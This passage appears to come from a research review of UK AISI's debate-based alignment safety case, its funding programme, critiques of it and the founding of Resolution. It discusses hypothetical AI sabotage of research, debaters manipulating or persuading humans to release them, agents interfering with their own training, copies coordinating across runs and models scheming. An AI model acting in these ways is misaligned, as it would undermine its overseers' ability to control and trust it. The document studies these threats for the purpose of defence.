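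Bob's list of marked questions would also be far too long to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it afresh about each question that comes up. Developers would test Cliff on a sample of them to check that it does not reject too many questions. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post proposes no way to avoid this.

Another exchange under the post was about how to choose ε when there are no known correct answers to check people's answers against. The respondent said that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, an option the respondent conceded "isn't amazing". This method sets ε by how much caution still allows useful progress, so the guarantee holds only if people's real error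 rate happens to be lower than ε.

### Few errors, or few at a time

The last part of the safety argument accepts that some errors will remain and relies on a low-stakes setting. One commenter expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all of them together to subvert this setting by persuading a person to let them out. The commenter also found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths to the judge, and thought a "manipulation tug-of-war" was more likely.

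Buhl called these sensible criticisms and agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. She said the sketch underemphasised the chance that the safeguards would fail, whether because the agent persuaded someone or interfered with its own continued training inside the data centre. The team had spent less time on this part because it ultimately wanted to extend the argument to high-stakes uses, which would look quite different. She was also unsure whether debaters would learn honesty rather than manipulation. She thought honesty had a better chance in debates that follow one subclaim at a time, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency. This applies less well to prover-estimator debate, which is weak against words that change their meaning.

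Much of the disagreement was about timing. The commenter doubted that there would be a long, stable period in which AI is good enough to help with alignment research but not yet radically superhuman, and said this was partly because they were thinking of kinds of AI other than language models. Buhl expected a period in which other controls could keep the system confined while debate caught subtler sabotage.

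Even if the confinement holds, a low average error rate is not enough to prevent sabotage. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, that 1% of its actions are bad, and that successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the agent would take 10 bad actions per run on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. But if all the actions are bad in 1% of runs and none are in the rest, the average error rate is the same and the chance of sabotage is 1%. With two 12-hour runs a day, sabotage would happen about once every seven weeks.

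A competent saboteur could do better still by taking exactly 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, which also averages 1%. Since Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if such a saboteur had chosen it, the average alone only shows that sabotage succeeds in at most a third of runs. They do propose using a probability distribution over the error rate, but the result depends heavily on how much that distribution allows errors to cluster.

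Continued training should help with failures that the judge can recognise, because updates would start to correct the agent during a bad run, but how much it helps depends on the delay between updates. In one version of the claim, the agent's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to D(k√T + ε′T), where D is the most harm one action can do, k is the number of actions between updates, T is the total number of actions and ε′ is the error rate after training. With updates every 10 actions, an error rate of 1% and a run of 1,000 actions, the first term in the brackets is about 316 and the second is 10. The terms become equal only after a million actions. For a short run, this bound therefore depends much more on how often developers update the model than on its error rate after training.

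Updates do not fix errors that the judge cannot recognise, and those errors are also the most likely to occur together. The final check, which requires a paper to pass several debates, has the same weakness. If each of five debates had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, all five would miss it one time in 100,000. If the judge had the same blind spot in every debate and that caused all the misses, all five would miss it one time in ten.

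Buhl and colleagues identified several other ways the count of bad actions could go wrong. Continued training might make the agent more capable, so that it needed fewer of them. The agent might write statements that mislead without being false. Resetting the data centre might not stop separate runs from working together, because copies of one model could each predict what the others would do. The team had also not settled what counts as an "action" in the data centre, and the numbers in any such calculation depend on that definition.

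## The agenda as a government research programme, and its authors' change of course

The Alignment Team had another reason for handing the sketch's gaps to outside specialists. It argued in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that alignment research is hard to coordinate because the most useful problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing. Researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much. A sketch breaks one large claim into smaller ones, so a specialist can see what to prove and what to assume.

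One of the team's example problems is finding the inputs that would make a model behave badly. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can work on this without having to decode a whole network, while those who work on debate can assume it is solved. The team thought that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment, and that most of these people would not need to understand the whole safety argument.

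### The Alignment Project

AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in summer 2025 to pay for this work. Transformer reported the launch under the headline *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 of them were very promising and that the fund needed another £13–17 million to support them.

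By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

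Neither the press release nor the fund's website gives how many grants concern debate. According to the AI Security Institute, the projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One of them, at Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, includes a system with a prover and a verifier, which has something in common with debate. Many of the alignment questions in the fund's research agenda are about scalable oversight and debate, but the institute warned readers not to take this as a sign of priority. It said the amount of detail mostly reflected what its own teams and their collaborators had worked on so far.

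The government planned a second funding round for summer 2026. The fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

Commenting on the 2025 agenda post, Charlie Steiner said he did not expect debate to "pan out", but was glad that the team had still arrived at subproblems that would be broadly useful. He sorted them into theorems about debate and attempts to make vague ideas precise, and thought the agenda also needed a third kind, which was finding safe ways for AI systems to learn ideas without a definition. He thought this would be needed for ideas such as systematic human error, because trying to define them fully may turn out to be as large a problem as alignment itself. A team member replied, agreeing that it was important for some of the results to be independent of debate. Writing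 the sketch had also persuaded the team member that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had thought, which they found encouraging because it might be tractable.

### An objection from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI researchers use safety cases. They work at the University of York on safety assurance, the field that developed the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in this tradition begin by listing the ways a system could cause harm, and keep revising the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired.

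Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases are mostly attempts to show, after a model has been built, that it is safe to release. They point out that an aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. AI researchers often justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but that record is weak evidence if the researchers borrow the name and few of the techniques.

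The criticism fits the debate sketch less well than some of AISI's other work, because most of the sketch is about how to train the model and how to keep training it once it is in use. Feakins and colleagues cite the sketch in their own example of a safety case, where debate is one of the controls a developer might apply during development. They also treat safety cases as a way to establish that a system is safe, and do not discuss using unfinished ones to find research problems.

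However, their point about starting with hazards does apply to the sketch. It starts with one training method, debate, and works through one hazard, sabotage of research, so its open problems are mostly about what debate needs in order to work. A team that started with a list of hazards might have identified different problems. For example, Feakins and colleagues suggest that a safe organisational culture may become more important as systems become more capable.

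### Theory inside a government

Irving has given reasons both for and against doing this kind of research in government. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed such research mostly needed a company's models and scale. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls that belief "a bad take". He still thinks some work is best done inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to the newest models. But he believes people at AI companies come to see this work as the part that matters, and that their safety research covers a narrow range of strategies as a result.

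He also writes that AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is in government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that working in government, unlike working at companies, had brought him close to national security, policy and other governments, which sometimes listen only to a fellow government. This closeness helps much more with testing models and advising ministers than with proving theorems about debate. For theory, the main advantage of government is probably its power to bring funders together. A small nonprofit would struggle to get OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several governments to pay into one fund.

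Irving did not find bureaucracy a serious obstacle. He said AISI was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined and became slightly more bureaucratic as it grew. Hiring was harder, since AISI attracts strong junior people much more easily than senior researchers. Pay may be part of the reason, though Irving did not blame it. AISI's job advertisement *Sub Team Lead*, for a post running its research on controlling AI systems, offers £105,000 to £145,000 a year. Resolution, the nonprofit Irving later co-founded, promises pay well above academic and nonprofit norms, but without the equity that AI companies offer.

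One advantage of working in government is access to models. UK AISI says it has priority access to top models, while Resolution expects that companies may refuse it access to their most advanced models unless it invests heavily in security.

### Safety research that AI systems do themselves

The 2025 agenda left automated alignment research for later, and the team took it up in May 2026. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps gather evidence that the next one is safe. The agents and their human colleagues combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is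 scheming.

They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in predictable ways. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Scientists in other fields also make poor judgements, but later work often exposes their mistakes, as experiments eventually did with nineteenth-century physicists' belief that an aether carried light. In alignment, researchers may discover a mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

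Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents doing research to be harder to find than mistakes by people, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. The agents may also make errors that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why debate and similar methods may not solve this. One is that splitting a question into parts can leave parts that still need judgement. For example, a judge may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next model is scheming, and experts may disagree. Wei Dai had raised a similar worry about unfamiliar philosophical questions, but here it concerns everyday safety research. They still think splitting is useful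 if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they do not know how often this is true in alignment.

The other reason is that the parts have to be combined. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave, the "persona selection model". If the theory is wrong, all ten can fail at once, and anyone who has treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

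As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer initially thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper halves the odds of scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, fifty times as high.

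Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem. If someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, any two of the three coins look independent, but any two also determine the third. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once. Using only a few key papers would make the sum easier, but people would then have to trust an agent to choose them.

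Debate could help with a shared assumption that the debaters know about, because the estimator in prover-estimator debate could lower the probability it assigns to the conclusion. Debate offers less protection against a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. The protocol's revised definition of stability makes it more cautious about evidence like the ten papers, but someone still has to estimate how likely the papers are to be wrong together.

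### Would people believe the AI's papers?

One commenter on LessWrong thought the paper put too much emphasis on overconfidence and too little on bad evidence. People usually trust delegated work less than their own. If they know that some AI-made research is poor but cannot tell which, they will discount all of it. A million AI-made papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-made ones. The main harm would be lost productivity, although some overconfidence could remain because people accept weak evidence for what they already believe.

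Another participant agreed that knowing how much to trust such research was probably a core problem. They had been building tools to show the assumptions and datasets shared by several pieces of work, but had not yet made one they preferred to their usual way of working.

Distrust makes a disaster less likely, but it has to apply to the research as a whole. If people are wary enough that each paper shifts the odds by only 10%, but they still treat the papers as independent, ten papers shift the odds by a factor of 2.6. A hundred papers, which AI agents could easily write, shift them by a factor of almost 14,000.

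Other commenters questioned how the paper depicts research. One compared it to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008, when analysts estimated correlations using data from a period of only rising house prices. The commenter argued that better ways of combining the evidence would probably not have helped, because nobody involved had reason to question how the problem was framed. Another asked why the paper was about testing the next model, since many people hope that AI researchers will build a whole new theory of alignment. A specialist in verification thought part of the problem was easier than the paper suggested, because engineers in other fields can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover.

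The paper partly revises the team's 2025 position. In the agenda post, the team had already noted that an AI researcher could be "honest but wrong", which was why it wanted separate sketches for automated alignment. But it had also hoped that honest systems could do alignment research without the risk of sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues now argue that the research could go disastrously wrong even without sabotage, and that no existing oversight protocol deals satisfactorily with correlated evidence.

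The sketch's own example holds up fairly well, because later experiments can expose an agent's wrong answer about how a model should store its working context. But the sketch was ultimately meant for a harder case, in which AI agents do research that helps to establish that their more dangerous successors are safe. Scalable oversight remains one of the paper's two leading approaches. The other is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues call for new oversight protocols that can handle correlated evidence, and suggest testing them on questions that experts can answer but the judges cannot.

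### Resolution

In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the Alignment Team announced a new nonprofit together with four people from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They called it Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. Irving says he left AISI because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He planned to stay on as an adviser.

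The founders think AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear, with methods that work but give little idea of when they will fail. Resolution is meant to find reasons for confidence before anyone builds a superintelligent system. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The founders considered joining an AI company but wanted to be free to raise the alarm ("we might need to yell"). They also feared being drawn into the companies' mostly experimental approaches.

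Debate has a smaller place in the launch post than in the 2025 agenda. It comes under scalable oversight, one of five research areas, alongside learning theory, game theory, the study of models' personas and attempts to work out mechanically what models know. The founders do not know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. They still hope to prove asymptotic guarantees, but only under assumptions about training, and they do not aim to prove them for neural networks. They also write that a method like debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria, the difficulty that Guan and Hou's experiment pointed to. They hope learning theory will show which equilibria training can reach.

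Irving was blunter in his interview with 80,000 Hours, a year after he and his co-authors published prover-estimator debate. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem". He also said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops sharply, so experiments with them provide little evidence about debates between superintelligent systems.

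The larger change is who will do the research. Irving described AISI's approach as a bet on field building, and said that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution will still hire people, but plans to spend heavily on AI agents that do mathematics and run experiments. He expects this approach to suit theoretical work, because a proof can be checked.

This puts Resolution in the position that Irving and Pfau warned about in May as co-authors of the paper on automated alignment. Resolution cites the paper in its launch post and admits that automation may not work in time, even with agents that are not scheming. Proofs are a partial answer. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions describe a real AI system. The founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics,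 and that even a formal proof about a simplified model will need experiments to support it.

Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving will initially be the only funder. The base grant alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024.

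Early reactions were mostly favourable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that organisations like this one improve the chances of finding better alignment techniques while staying independent enough to raise the alarm about AI companies. A commenter on Resolution's LessWrong launch post called the agenda "genuinely promising" and recommended adding research on what goals a powerful AI should have.

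AISI has a new director, Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser on AI who helped set up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment in August. It is unclear who now leads the institute's alignment research, or whether debate is still its focus. Buhl, the sketch's lead author, is not among Resolution's named founders, but more researchers from the Alignment Team are joining, according to the launch post.
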